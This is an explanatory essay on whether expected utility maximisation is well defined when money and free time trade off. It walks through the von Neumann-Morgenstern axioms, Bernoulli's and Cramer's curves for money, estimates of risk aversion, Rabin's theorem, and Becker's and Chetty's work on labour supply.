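# Is utility maximisation well defined when money, time and other goals trade off against each other?

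## What does it mean to maximise utility, and what might be vague about it?

Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs and preferences bear on its choices, and which choices would be rational. When an agent is unsure what its acts will lead to, the theory's central rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. To calculate an act's expected utility, the agent gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. The idea goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738, and its modern form to *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Game theory and much of economics still depend on it. Some writers on AI use it too. *Utility Functions*, a guide for theorists of artificial general intelligence, recommends utility functions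 as a model of future superintelligences.

A common complaint is that the rule "maximise utility" has no definite content, because nobody can say what the numbers are. Suppose Dana is choosing between two job offers, one with more pay and the other with more leave. To maximise, she needs a single quantity to make as large as possible. That quantity can't be money, since an extra thousand dollars matters less to her the richer she is. It can't be time either, since she sometimes pays to save an hour and sometimes gives up an hour for pay, and the price at which she switches depends on how tired she is and how much money she has. She also can't score money and time separately and add the scores, because a free week is worth more when she has money to travel. Similarly, a firm told to get both the highest price and the highest sales has no definite aim until someone decides how much of one it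 should give up for the other, and a general intelligence would have far more than two things to trade. If no fact settles the exchange rates, the claim that it maximises utility is incomplete. The economist Wim Naudé has published a related argument that expected utility theory restricts AI systems to narrow applications, or "small worlds".

Decision theorists start from an agent's preferences among whole packages of money and time, and derive a number for each package from those preferences. The complaint assumes the reverse order, in which the agent first finds a common unit for money and time, then works out what each package is worth, and then chooses.

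### Preferences and their order

A preference ranks one option above, below or level with another. The philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman, in the chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, calls it a total comparative evaluation because it covers everything the agent considers relevant. If Bonnie stays home because she promised to babysit, in everyday speech we might say she would prefer to go out with her friends, but an economist would say that, all things considered, she prefers to stay home.

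The things Dana ranks have to be just as complete. Hausman has no general preference between "a cup of coffee" and "a bottle of beer"; it depends on whether he is having breakfast or has just mowed the lawn on a hot afternoon. So in decision theory, an outcome describes everything the agent cares about in one possible result. For Dana, that is an amount of money and an amount of free time. A thousand dollars added to a fortune and a thousand dollars added to nothing belong to different outcomes, which she may rank however she likes.

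Preferences also differ from choices. In Hausman's example, Romeo takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead. He could have eloped with her, but his choice does not show that he preferred death to eloping. Choices are evidence of preferences only when combined with an assumption about the agent's beliefs. Guala accordingly treats preferences as dispositions that depend on beliefs and could have many different kinds of underlying mechanism, so having a preference does not require any particular feeling.

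Suppose Dana lists her packages on lined paper, with better ones on higher rows and ties on the same row. Any numbering that gives higher rows higher numbers is an ordinal utility function, which represents only the order of her preferences. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when she can rank every pair and her rankings never run in a circle, a result set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*. If the result of every act is certain, an ordinal utility function is all she needs. Maximising it means taking an available option that she ranks at least as high as every other.

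When outcomes are uncertain, ranking them is not enough to determine which choice maximises expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If staying dry with free hands scores 10, staying dry with the umbrella 5, and getting wet 0, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the same outcomes score 8, 4 and 2, their order is unchanged, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it.

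The oldest and most serious version of the complaint about vagueness comes from Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists". Early in the twentieth century, they argued that choosing tea over coffee shows that tea ranks higher but cannot show by how much. Wolfgang Schwarz argues in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* that if they were right, whether an act maximises expected utility would often depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers, and the rule to maximise it would be indefensible.

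### The four axioms

Frank Ramsey solved this problem in 1926, and von Neumann later rediscovered the solution in a simpler form. If an agent ranks gambles as well as certain outcomes, its rankings reveal more than the order in which it prefers the outcomes. The method requires the agent's preferences to satisfy four conditions, the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Three of Dana's possible packages can illustrate them: $2,000 with 15 free days (the leave package), $6,000 with 5 free days (the cash package), and $3,000 with 8 free days (the mixed package).

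Completeness requires that, for any two options, she either prefers one or ranks them exactly equal. She must rank the leave package against the cash package, however hard she finds the comparison. Many philosophers deny that a rational agent must be able to rank every pair, and an agent who leaves some pairs unranked has incomplete preferences.

Transitivity requires Dana's rankings to chain together, so if she prefers leave to cash and cash to mixed, she must also prefer leave to mixed. The usual defence is that an agent with circular preferences would be open to a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off for certain. If Dana kept her first two preferences but preferred mixed to leave, she would pay a dollar to swap the mixed package for cash, another to swap cash for leave, and a third to swap leave for mixed, which is where she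 began. Schwarz points out that this version fails if Dana foresees the whole sequence. She then knows that she will make the last swap, so the second swap really leads to the mixed package at a total cost of three dollars. She prefers cash at a cost of one dollar, so she stops after the first swap, with something she likes better than what she started with. Schwarz repairs the argument by arranging the swaps differently, so that even a far-sighted agent with circular preferences pays for a package it could have kept for nothing.

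Continuity requires that if an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between Y for certain and a gamble that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. Somebody who put free time absolutely first would violate this. Given a choice between $100 for certain and a gamble between one free day and nothing, they would take the gamble if it offered any chance of the free day, even one in a billion, and the $100 if it offered none. No probability would make them indifferent. Continuity can look unreasonable when one of the outcomes is death, because few people think they would accept any risk of dying for $10. But the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, and crossing a street carries a small risk of death.

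Independence is the condition that mixing the same third option into two others, with the same probability, doesn't change which of the two the agent prefers. For any Z and any p above zero, the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers "X with probability p, otherwise Z" to "Y with probability p, otherwise Z". If Dana prefers the leave package to the cash package, she also prefers "heads leave, tails mixed" to "heads cash, tails mixed". The reasoning is that tails brings the same result either way, so only heads can matter. The axiom concerns outcomes that never both happen, like heads and tails, so it still allows money to make free days more valuable within a single package, where Dana gets both.

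Independence has drawn more criticism than the other three, though von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated it explicitly. Mongin (1997) writes in *Expected Utility Theory* that Marschak, and Herstein and Milnor, derived the formula from explicit axioms in the early 1950s. Many presentations add a fifth assumption, that the agent treats a gamble whose prizes are further gambles as equal to a one-stage gamble with the same chances of each final prize. Hausman notes that this assumption rules out enjoying the gambling itself.

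### From a gamble to a number

Given the axioms, the construction is short.

If the best package on offer is $10,000 with 20 free days and the worst is no money and no free days, we can give the best a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. These numbers are a convention, like marking the freezing and boiling points of water as 0 and 100 on a thermometer.

Next, we offer Dana a choice between the cash package for certain and a gamble that gives the best package with probability p and the worst otherwise. She keeps the cash package at p = 0.5 but takes the gamble at p = 0.8. We narrow the range until we find the point where she no longer minds which she gets, which continuity guarantees exists. Suppose this happens at p = 0.6. Then the utility of the cash package is 0.6. We repeat the procedure for the other packages, and suppose the answers are 0.7 for leave and 0.4 for mixed.

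| Package | Indifference point p | Utility, worst = 0 and best = 1 | Utility, worst = 20 and best = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000, 20 free days | – | 1 | 120 |
| $2,000, 15 free days | 0.7 | 0.7 | 90 |
| $6,000, 5 free days | 0.6 | 0.6 | 80 |
| $3,000, 8 free days | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60 |
| No money, no free days | – | 0 | 20 |

No one asked Dana to put a dollar value on a free day. She compared whole packages with gambles over whole packages, using probability as the common scale. Her answers already reflect any feelings she has about the shrinking value of extra money, or about holidays with nothing to spend.

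These numbers also determine what she should choose in other cases. Suppose she can have the cash package for certain or toss a coin to get either the leave package or the mixed one. By independence, she can replace each prize with the gamble she ranks equal to it. Leave becomes a 0.7 chance of the best package, and mixed becomes a 0.4 chance of it. The coin toss is then worth a 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55 chance of the best package, with the worst otherwise. The cash package is worth a 0.6 chance, so she should keep it. The 0.55 is an expected utility, and we derived it from the axioms without assuming that she cares about expected utilities. If she tosses the coin anyway, and has not changed her mind, she has broken one of the axioms.

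A package better than the supposed best can still be given a utility. If Dana is indifferent between getting the old best for certain and an even chance of the new package or the worst, the new package has utility 2, because the old best has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved the general result that an agent's preferences over gambles satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks every gamble as the agent does. That function is unique except for its zero point and unit, so if U is one such function, every other has the form aU + b, with a greater than zero. The last column of the table uses 100U + 20. On that scale the coin toss scores 75 and the cash package 80, so the advice is the same. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. Ten and twenty degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so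 "twice as hot" means nothing on these scales, but comparisons of gaps hold on both. In Dana's case, the gap between the worst package and the cash package is one and a half times the gap between the cash package and the best, whichever column one reads. A scale with this property is called cardinal, and it answers the ordinalists, at least for agents that satisfy the axioms.

### What the number stands for

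Utility of this kind is subjective only in the sense that it is relative to the agent. Dana's brother, who has plenty of money and hardly any leave, might put the cash package at 0.3. This does not make utility ill defined, just as distance to Paris is well defined even though it is different from Lyon and from Lille. But the two scales do not allow a comparison between the siblings. Two people could give identical answers to every question about gambles while one is delighted with the best package and the other finds it merely the least bad. Judging whether Dana or her brother would gain more from a week off requires some further standard.

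Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick used "utility" differently, to mean pleasure or happiness, a quantity that outcomes produce in people. On that reading the complaint about money and time has force, because someone would have to measure how much pleasure a dollar and an hour each give and then add the amounts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces how Pareto gave up on measuring pleasure and used preference instead, and how Ramsey and von Neumann and Morgenstern later derived magnitudes from preferences alone. In the modern sense, utility is a number that records where a package stands in Dana's ranking, not something she wants in addition to money and free days.

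Scholars disagree about whether a utility function also measures how strongly an agent prefers one thing to another. Hausman says that it does, so a larger gap in utility means a stronger preference. Mongin reports that the debates of the 1950s largely went against this reading, because the numbers come from choices among gambles, and without a further axiom there is no reason to expect them to match differences in how strongly the agent wants things. The economist John Harsanyi was a prominent dissenter. The dispute doesn't affect what Dana should choose, since both sides rank her gambles identically. A second worry is that an agent whose preferences fit a utility function need not have one in any deeper sense. The philosophers Hampton, Zynda, and Meacham and Weisberg all note that the same preferences also fit other models, in which the agent does not maximise expected utility.

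Expected utility theory is used both as a norm, the claim that an agent's preferences ought to satisfy the axioms, and as a description, the claim that people's preferences do satisfy them. The evidence is against the descriptive claim. The best-known counterexample comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone draws one of a hundred tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. Many people take the certain sum. The second choice is between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33, with nothing on the rest. Many of the same people now choose the $2,500 gamble. But the second choice is the first with $2,400 removed from the same 66 tickets on both sides. The first answer requires that 0.34 × U($2,400) be greater than 0.33 × U($2,500) + 0.01 ×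 U($0), and the second requires that it be smaller, so no utility function over sums of money fits both.

Some theorists conclude that such people are irrational, and others that independence is too strict. A third group describes the outcomes more finely, so that "nothing, after turning down a sure $2,400" counts as worse than plain "nothing", but this is open to the objection that the axioms then rule nothing out. The theorem holds on any of these views, because it provides a definite utility function for every agent that meets the axioms, and only for those agents.

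### Six things "vague" might mean

Someone who calls utility maximisation vague could have any of six faults in mind, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

- The payoffs may be unknown to the observer: Dana has a definite indifference point for every package, but nobody has asked her the questions that would reveal it.
- They may be different between agents, so that the cash package has no worth apart from its worth to Dana or to her brother.
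- They may be underdetermined, in that several utility functions, differing in more than zero point and unit, fit all the evidence about her.
- They may be indeterminate, which is to say that there is no fact of the matter about how she ranks some packages, and no amount of questioning would turn one up.
- The expected utility may be undefined even though every outcome has a utility, as in Nover and Hájek's Pasadena game, where the weighted wins and losses of an endless series add up to different totals depending on the order of adding.
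- Or the theory may be empty, because whatever an agent did would count as maximising some utility function or other.

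## Does the diminishing value of money make payoffs ambiguous?

If extra money matters less to Dana the richer she is, a sum of money seems to have no fixed worth even to her. The same observation led to the first theory of expected utility. Early eighteenth-century mathematicians valued a gamble at its average winnings. Daniel Bernoulli objected to this in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738). He imagined a very poor man who comes by a lottery ticket with equal chances of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing, which makes its average winnings 10,000 ducats. Bernoulli thought the man would not be foolish to sell the ticket for 9,000, but a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. He wrote that a thing's price is the same for everyone, while its utility depends on the circumstances of the person judging it. He therefore proposed averaging the utilities of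 a gamble's possible results instead of the sums of money.

Bernoulli then supposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what the person already has, so a ducat adds half as much for someone with twice the fortune. If x is wealth and y is utility, then dy = b dx/x for some constant b, and adding up the small gains makes utility proportional to the logarithm of wealth. Every doubling of wealth therefore adds the same amount of utility, whether from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $1 million to $2 million.

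Suppose an agent with logarithmic utility has $10,000, and someone offers it a coin toss that pays $10,000 on heads and costs $5,000 on tails. On average the bet gains $2,500. Heads would double the agent's wealth and tails would halve it, and on a logarithmic curve a halving takes away exactly what a doubling adds:

½ log 20,000 + ½ log 5,000 = log 10,000

The agent is therefore indifferent. It would accept the bet if the loss were $4,999 and refuse if the loss were $5,001. If the same agent has $100,000, the bet leaves it with either $110,000 or $95,000. This has the same expected utility as having about $102,225 for certain, so the bet is worth about $2,225 to the agent, and it accepts.

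A different curve leads to different choices. Bernoulli quotes a 1728 letter in which the mathematician Gabriel Cramer suggested that the value of money grows with its square root. If we apply Cramer's curve to total wealth, an agent with $10,000 would risk up to about $6,570 on the same coin toss. Cramer's agent would therefore accept the toss if the possible loss were $6,000, while Bernoulli's would refuse it, so a single offer could show that one of the curves is wrong about a given person. Bernoulli used his own curve to advise a merchant shipping goods worth 10,000 rubles from Amsterdam to Petersburg, a route on which five ships in a hundred sink. If insurance costs 800 rubles, the merchant should buy it only if the rest of his fortune is below 5,043 rubles.

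### How fast does the value fall?

Both curves belong to a family that macroeconomists use widely:

U(C) = C^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or log C when γ = 1

Here C is the amount of money the agent has to live on, and γ is its relative risk aversion. The marginal utility of a dollar is C^(−γ), so doubling C divides the value of an extra dollar by 2^γ. At γ = 0, every dollar is worth the same. Cramer's curve has γ = 0.5 and Bernoulli's has γ = 1. At γ = 2, doubling C cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter. γ is roughly the percentage by which marginal utility falls when C rises by 1%. Economists call this family of curves "constant relative risk aversion" because γ is the same at every level of wealth. An agent that would stake half of $10,000 on an even chance of doubling it would do the same with half of $10 million.

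"Money has diminishing value" becomes definite once we specify γ, but choosing γ is harder because estimates disagree. *Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies, all based on how people's spending over time relates to the returns on their investments. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish larger estimates, the paper puts the mean at about 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. At γ = 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of a dollar to them, and at γ = 7 it divides that value by 128. Other economists infer γ from how working hours respond to wages.

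Some of this spread could come from differences between data sets. Kimball, Reck and colleagues (2024), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited*, put several kinds of question to the same people. In February 2005 interviewers telephoned a representative sample of 278 Americans, and in August they put the same questions to 207 of them again. The choices were all imaginary:

- On risk, people chose between a job that guaranteed their current income for life and a job with even chances of doubling it or cutting it by some fraction, such as a third. In a version with smaller stakes, the possible rise was only 20%.
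- On timing, they chose between paying $200 now for a necessary purchase and paying more, at first $250, in a year's time, after their income had doubled. The faster money loses value for someone, the more willing they should be to wait. Another set of questions held income constant, to separate this from ordinary impatience.
- On inequality, they judged which would make a bigger difference, $1,000 to a family with their own income or $4,000 to a similar family with twice as much. Anyone who finds these equal has a γ of 2. Another version compared their own family with one on half its income.
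- On giving, parents with children aged 30 or over said whether they would hand 5% of their income to a grown child who had less to live on, and whether they would do so if a tax credit covered half the cost. A parent with a high γ responds little to the lower cost.

| Kind of choice | Median γ | Fall in the value of a dollar when money doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | 0.59 | 1.5 times |
| Inequality (half the income) | 2.28 | 4.9 times |
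| Inequality (twice the income) | 2.74 | 6.7 times |
| Risk (income may double) | 4.72 | 26 times |
| Risk (income may rise by 20%) | 12.92 | about 7,700 times |
| Giving to one's children | 13.20 | about 9,400 times |

The last column is 2^γ. No single curve could produce all of these medians.

Individuals' answers show a similar pattern. People's values of γ on the two versions of the risk questions had a correlation of 0.87, and those on the two inequality versions had a correlation of 0.84. The correlations between different kinds of choice were mostly weak. They were around 0.3 for most pairs of risk and inequality questions, and timing had almost no relation to either. The exception was a correlation of about −0.6 between timing and giving, which Kimball and colleagues suspect comes partly from how they asked the questions. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2013), in *Is there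 one unifying concept of utility?*, also found no correlation between utility under risk and utility over time in two experiments, and utility under risk was again more curved.

The survey asked about imaginary choices, and people's answers may not match what they would do if they really had to give up a job or pay a child's rent. Kimball and colleagues concede that wording affects the answers. In the inequality questions, for example, people leaned towards whichever family the interviewer described as having an income like their own, which may be why the two medians differ. Answers also changed between interviews. Of the 112 people who gave the most cautious answers about the larger job risk in February and took part again in August, 71% repeated them. Of the 15 who gave the boldest answers, only a fifth repeated them, and a third switched to the most cautious. The statistical model allows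 for random error of this kind, but it can't remove a bias that affects everyone. The figure for giving is also imprecise, because only 97 parents answered the questions about it.

The exact medians are therefore less reliable than the differences between people. In other surveys, answers to the same job questions correlate with whether people smoke or hold risky investments. Differences in question format might also explain part of the gap between timing and giving, but they can't easily explain the gap between the two risk medians, because those questions had the same format and differed mainly in the size of the stakes.

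### Rabin's theorem

Rabin (2000), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, had already proved that diminishing marginal utility of wealth has extreme implications when it is used to explain caution over small stakes. Suppose someone would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich or poor she was. If diminishing marginal utility explains her refusal, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

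We can see why by dividing her wealth into steps of $110. Since she refuses the bet, the next $110 would add no more utility than she would lose with her last $100. Because marginal utility diminishes, her last $110 is worth at least 1.1 times as much as her last $100, and so at least 1.1 times as much as the next $110. This holds at every level of wealth, so each step is worth at most 10/11 of the step below it. If the next step up is worth 1 unit, all the steps above her, however many there are, are worth at most

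1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … = 11 units.

The nine steps below her current wealth total only $990, but they are worth at least 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁹, or about 14.9 units of utility. Losing $1,000 would therefore reduce her utility by more than unlimited wealth could increase it.

With constant relative risk aversion, refusing the small bet at just one level of wealth is enough to cause the problem, so it can arise even if nobody would refuse the bet at every level. An agent that refuses the bet when it has $10,000 must have a γ of about 9 or more, and it would also refuse to risk $850 for any gain. If it refuses when it has $100,000, its γ must be about 91 or more. An agent with Bernoulli's curve, by contrast, accepts the bet whenever it has more than $1,100. Bernoulli remarked that the old rule of averaging the money is approximately right for trivial stakes, because a short stretch of the curve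 is almost straight.

Caution over small sums must then have some other cause. The leading candidate is loss aversion, in which people judge results as gains or losses from their current position and give losses more weight. Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2020), in *Resolving Rabin's paradox*, tested the possible causes experimentally and concluded that judging results from a starting point explains the refusals. They found no contribution from the curvature of utility or the misweighing of probabilities.

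Cox and Sadiraj replied to Rabin that his argument works against expected utility of total wealth but not against expected utility of income, as Schechter (2006) reports in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*. If utility depends on the amount won or lost, refusing a bet today implies nothing about the value of money to a much richer person. This avoids the absurd conclusion but changes what counts as an outcome. Two people who both end up with $10,000 may have different utilities because one of them has just lost $100, so the theorist has to specify each person's starting point. Giving up expected utility doesn't necessarily avoid the problem either, because Safra and Segal (2008) showed in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* that similar arguments apply to many rival theories.

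### Several quantities with one name

A defender of utility can reply that the survey's medians differ because the questions measured different things. How much more a dollar means to a poor family than to a rich one is a different quantity from how much income someone would give up to avoid a gamble. Economists also estimate the marginal utility of income from how happy people say they are, a method that *Daniel Kahneman’s Underappreciated Last Published Paper* (2025) examines. Decision theory doesn't require all these numbers to match.

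Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, make this reply precise for two of the quantities, the value of money when nothing is at risk and the attitude to risk itself. They measure the value of money in units of a second good. The agent ranks riskless packages of m dollars and y units of the good by f(m) + y, so m dollars are worth f(m) units of it. If having more of the good never changes how the agent ranks gambles over money, the agent's utility for money must have the form u(m) = g(f(m)), where g is either a straight line or the curve (1 − e^(−αx))/α. The parameter α measures the agent's dislike of risk as such.

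Two agents can both value certain sums by Bernoulli's curve, f(m) = log m, and still differ in how much they dislike risk as such. If the first has no such dislike, its utility is log m and its γ is 1. If the second has α = 1, its utility is 1 − 1/m and its γ is 2. If each has $10,000, the first would risk up to $5,000 for an even chance of doubling its money, and the second only up to $3,333. Many economists had assumed that expected utility theory could not separate dislike of risk as such from the value of certain sums, and some built rival theories to do so.

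The reply refutes the claim that diminishing value leaves payoffs undefined. An agent needs only u to choose between gambles, and the von Neumann-Morgenstern construction determines u from the agent's preferences, regardless of how much of u's curvature comes from f and how much from g. Someone who doesn't know the agent's γ is missing a fact about the agent. The phrase "diminishing value of money" is ambiguous, but a speaker can easily fix that by saying which comparison they mean.

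It is a weaker defence of the idea that people have such a curve. The two risk questions were about the same quantity, but their medians differed by a factor of almost three. Li, Hsee and colleagues (2021) found in *The Psychology of Marginal Utility* that people largely ignore their current wealth when deciding, for example, how far to walk to claim a voucher. The statistician Andrew Gelman argues in *There is no utility function* that people's preferences need not be coherent, and that in general they don't exist until someone asks about them. The first point is right about many people, and it means that no utility function fits all their choices. The second is harder to reconcile with the survey, where people's answers about risk, and about inequality, were too closely related across different versions of the questions to be purely improvised.

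A utility function for money also holds only while the agent's other circumstances stay the same. Bernoulli mentions a rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom. The prisoner may value that gain more than a poorer man would, because it would free him. Bernoulli set such cases aside as rare exceptions, but the utility function doesn't cover them. Alaoui and Penta's yardstick has a similar limitation, since it must be a good whose value does not depend on how much money the agent has. Free time would not qualify for Dana, who values it more when she has money.

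## Can one utility function cover both money and time?

The value of money can depend on how much free time someone has, so a utility function that covers both has to assign a single number to each combination of the two. Economists have long used such functions to explain how many hours people work. In the simplest model, someone has a fixed number of hours in a week, works some of them for a wage and has the rest free. Their utility depends on c, the money they spend that week, and L, their hours of free time.

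A more general version comes from Becker (1965), in *A Theory of the Allocation of Time*. Becker observed that nearly every activity uses both money and time. Seeing a play takes a ticket and an evening, so its full cost is the price of the ticket plus the wages the playgoer could have earned instead. A $50 ticket to a three-hour play costs $110 in all for someone who earns $20 an hour, and $170 for someone who earns $40. People might seem to face two separate limits, one on money and one on time. Becker showed that there is really only one, because people can turn time into goods by working more:

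money spent + wage × hours not worked = other income + wage × all available hours

The simple model is the special case in which free time costs nothing except lost wages, and everything else costs only money.

### What an hour is worth

The value of an hour is the amount of money that would leave someone exactly as well off as one more free hour. For small changes, this is a ratio of marginal utilities:

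value of an hour = marginal utility of free time ÷ marginal utility of money

Dividing the marginal utility of an hour by the marginal utility of a dollar cancels the units of utility and leaves a price in dollars per hour. This price follows from the utility function, so nobody has to know it before writing the function down.

Suppose Omar, a freelance translator, has the utility function u = ln c + ln L, where c is his weekly spending in dollars, L is his weekly free hours, and ln is the natural logarithm. He spends $800 a week and has 40 free hours. One more free hour would add about 1/40, or 0.025, to his utility, and one more dollar would add about 1/800, or 0.00125. An hour is therefore worth 0.025 / 0.00125 = $20 to him. With this function, an hour is always worth c/L dollars.

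| Weekly spending | Free hours | Value of an hour |
|---|---|---|
| $800 | 40 | $20 |
| $1,600 | 40 | $40 |
| $800 | 20 | $40 |
| $1,600 | 80 | $20 |

Omar would gladly give up an hour for $30 in the first row and gladly pay $30 to get an hour back in the second. These choices are consistent because both follow from the same utility function, in which the exchange rate between money and time depends on how much of each he has. The rate also changes within a single large trade. Starting from the first row, Omar would pay at most $160 for ten more free hours, or $16 each, but would want at least $267 to give up ten, or about $27 each. The same reasoning applies to whole societies. Becker remarked in his Nobel lecture that time becomes more valuable as goods become more abundant, since even in rich countries a day has only 24 hours.

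If Omar can choose his hours, he works until an hour of free time is worth his hourly wage. Suppose he earns $20 an hour and has 80 hours a week to split between work and free time. He works 40 of them, which puts him in the first row of the table. If he then inherits an income of $400 a week, he cuts his work to 30 hours, spends $1,000 and has 50 free hours, so an hour is still worth $20. But if his job had a fixed 40-hour week, he would spend $1,200 with the inheritance and have 40 free hours, and an hour would be worth $30. So his wage is a reliable measure of what his time is worth only if he can adjust his hours.

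What the hour is spent on also matters. In 1971, the economist Allan DeSerpa proposed a model in which people care about the time an activity takes as well as what it produces, and each activity has a minimum length. Sanson (2007) explains in *DeSerpa's Time Allocation Model* that people in this model may spend longer than necessary on cooking because they like to cook. Becker would have said that a meal someone enjoys cooking and the same meal from a restaurant are different goods. The two models therefore differ mainly in how they describe an outcome.

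DeSerpa's approach has been influential in transport economics because it separates the value of a free hour from the value of an hour on a train. The benefit of a shorter journey is the value of the free time gained minus the value of the travel time it replaces. Hössinger, Aschauer and colleagues (2019) applied this in *A joint time-assignment and expenditure-allocation model* to week-long diaries kept by employed Austrians, using a logarithmic function much like Omar's. They estimated that a free hour was worth €8.17 on average, compared with a mean wage of €12.14. The difference implies that the average worker disliked the last hour of work and needed about €4 of the wage to make up for it. Time on public transport was slightly pleasant, worth €0.27 an hour, so saving an hour of it was worth about €7.90. Walking was unpleasant, so saving an hour of it was worth more than a free hour.

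### What choices without risk leave open

Mei is another translator, and her utility function is c × L. Omar's function, ln c + ln L, is the logarithm of hers, so they rank every package of money and free time identically. For both of them an hour is worth c/L, so they work the same hours at any given wage and would pay the same amount for a taxi that saves half an hour.

They part company over gambles. Suppose each has 40 free hours whatever happens, and can either spend $800 this week or toss a coin for $1,600 or $400. Omar is indifferent, because his curve for money is Bernoulli's. For Mei, $800 has a utility of 32,000, and the coin toss has an expected utility of ½ × 64,000 + ½ × 16,000 = 40,000. She takes the toss, and would go on preferring it until the certain sum reached $1,000. Omar's relative risk aversion, γ, is 1 and hers is 0. We could construct a translator with any other γ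 by using the function

u = (c × L)^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

and all of these translators would make the same choices between money and time as long as nothing was uncertain. Choices without risk therefore settle how an agent trades money for time, but they leave the scale of its utility open.

They also leave open whether money and time interact. Omar's utility is the sum of a score for money and a score for time, so a free hour adds the same amount whether he is rich or poor. Mei's function has complementarity, meaning that a free hour adds more utility the more money she has. Both would pay more for a free hour when they are rich, but Omar would do so only because each dollar matters less to him then. So Dana's willingness to pay more for a free week when she has money doesn't show that money makes the week itself better. We would have to offer her gambles to find out whether it does.

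### What working hours reveal about the value of money

In *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities*, Chetty (2006) narrowed the range of possible scales by combining evidence on how people respond to wages with evidence on what they spend after losing a job.

People work until the reward for another hour no longer outweighs its burden. The reward is the wage times the marginal utility of money. If the wage rises by 1%, someone who lives entirely on wages and works the same hours would also spend 1% more, which lowers the marginal utility of money by about γ%. The reward for an hour therefore changes by roughly (1 − γ)%, so the person works more if γ is below 1 and less if it is above 1.

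The effect is large when γ is high. Suppose several people each work 40 of their 80 available hours at $20 an hour and have no other income. Each scores free time by its logarithm and adds a score for money, but they have different values of γ. If everyone's wage doubles to $40, their new hours are:

| γ | Hours worked after the wage doubles |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 |
| 1 | 40 |
| 2 | 31 |
| 5 | 25 |

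Studies of working hours do not find drops as large as those in the last two rows. Real hourly wages in the United States rose roughly eightfold over the twentieth century and hours worked fell by 25%, according to figures that Chetty takes from the economist Casey Mulligan. In the example above, someone with a γ of 2 would respond to an eightfold rise by cutting their working week from 40 hours to fewer than 18.

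This argument does not apply to the translators with the function (c × L)^(1−γ)/(1−γ), who keep working 40 hours when their wages rise, however high their γ. When γ is above 1, an extra dollar matters more to them the more they work, perhaps because good meals and a comfortable home make long hours easier to bear. Spending and work are then complements, and if the complementarity is strong enough, it can cancel the pressure to cut back their hours.

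To measure it, Chetty looked at people whose working hours changed against their will. Suppose a worker could insure against losing her job at a fair price. She would plan her spending so that an extra dollar was worth the same to her whether or not she had a job, since otherwise she could gain by moving money from one situation to the other. If losing the job doubled her free time from 40 hours to 80, and she had the translators' function with a γ of 3, she would choose to spend 37% less while unemployed. With a γ of 1, she would not cut her spending at all. If she planned to cut it by 10%, her γ would be about 1.2.

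The studies Chetty cites find that spending falls by less than 10% after a job loss, and not at all among people with savings. Even 10% probably exaggerates the complementarity between spending and work, because people without savings or good insurance are forced to cut back. Since unemployment is usually temporary and people may put off adjusting to it, Chetty also considered longer-lasting changes. Food spending fell by 11% in the year that someone became disabled for the long term, and spending fell by less than 15% at retirement. From this evidence Chetty set an upper bound of 0.15% on the difference in spending that goes with a 1% difference in work.

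The paper then calculates γ from 33 sets of estimates of how working hours respond to wages and to other income. The estimates come from varied sources, including tax reforms, lottery winnings in Massachusetts and comparisons between Europe and the United States. If there is no complementarity, the values of γ range from 0.15 to 1.78, with a mean of 0.71. At the upper bound for complementarity, the mean rises to 0.97. Both means are close to 1, the value of γ for Bernoulli's logarithmic curve.

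The mean reflects less variety than the number 33 suggests, because one survey of men's working hours accounts for 20 of the 33 sets. Its average γ is 0.63. The other 13 sets average 0.83 without complementarity and 1.20 at the upper bound. Chetty gives 2 as the overall limit on γ, but two of the sets slightly exceed it at the upper bound, at 2.25 and 2.30.

For those two sets, which use the twentieth-century trend, Chetty compares a 25% fall in hours with a 700% rise in wages, concludes that hours fall by about 0.035% for each 1% rise in wages, and doubles this to be cautious. For changes this large, it is more usual to compare logarithms, which gives about 0.14%. Using that figure in Chetty's formula would raise the two values of γ to about 2 without complementarity and about 2.6 with it. A limit of 2 is therefore a little too strict for the long-run evidence, although most of the other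 studies give values well below it.

Another objection is that many employees can't choose their hours. Chetty replies that such restrictions should weaken people's responses to wages and to other income by similar amounts, and that γ depends on the ratio of the two responses. Studies of whether people work at all, which is often easier to choose than the number of hours, also imply low values of γ, averaging 0.29 without complementarity.

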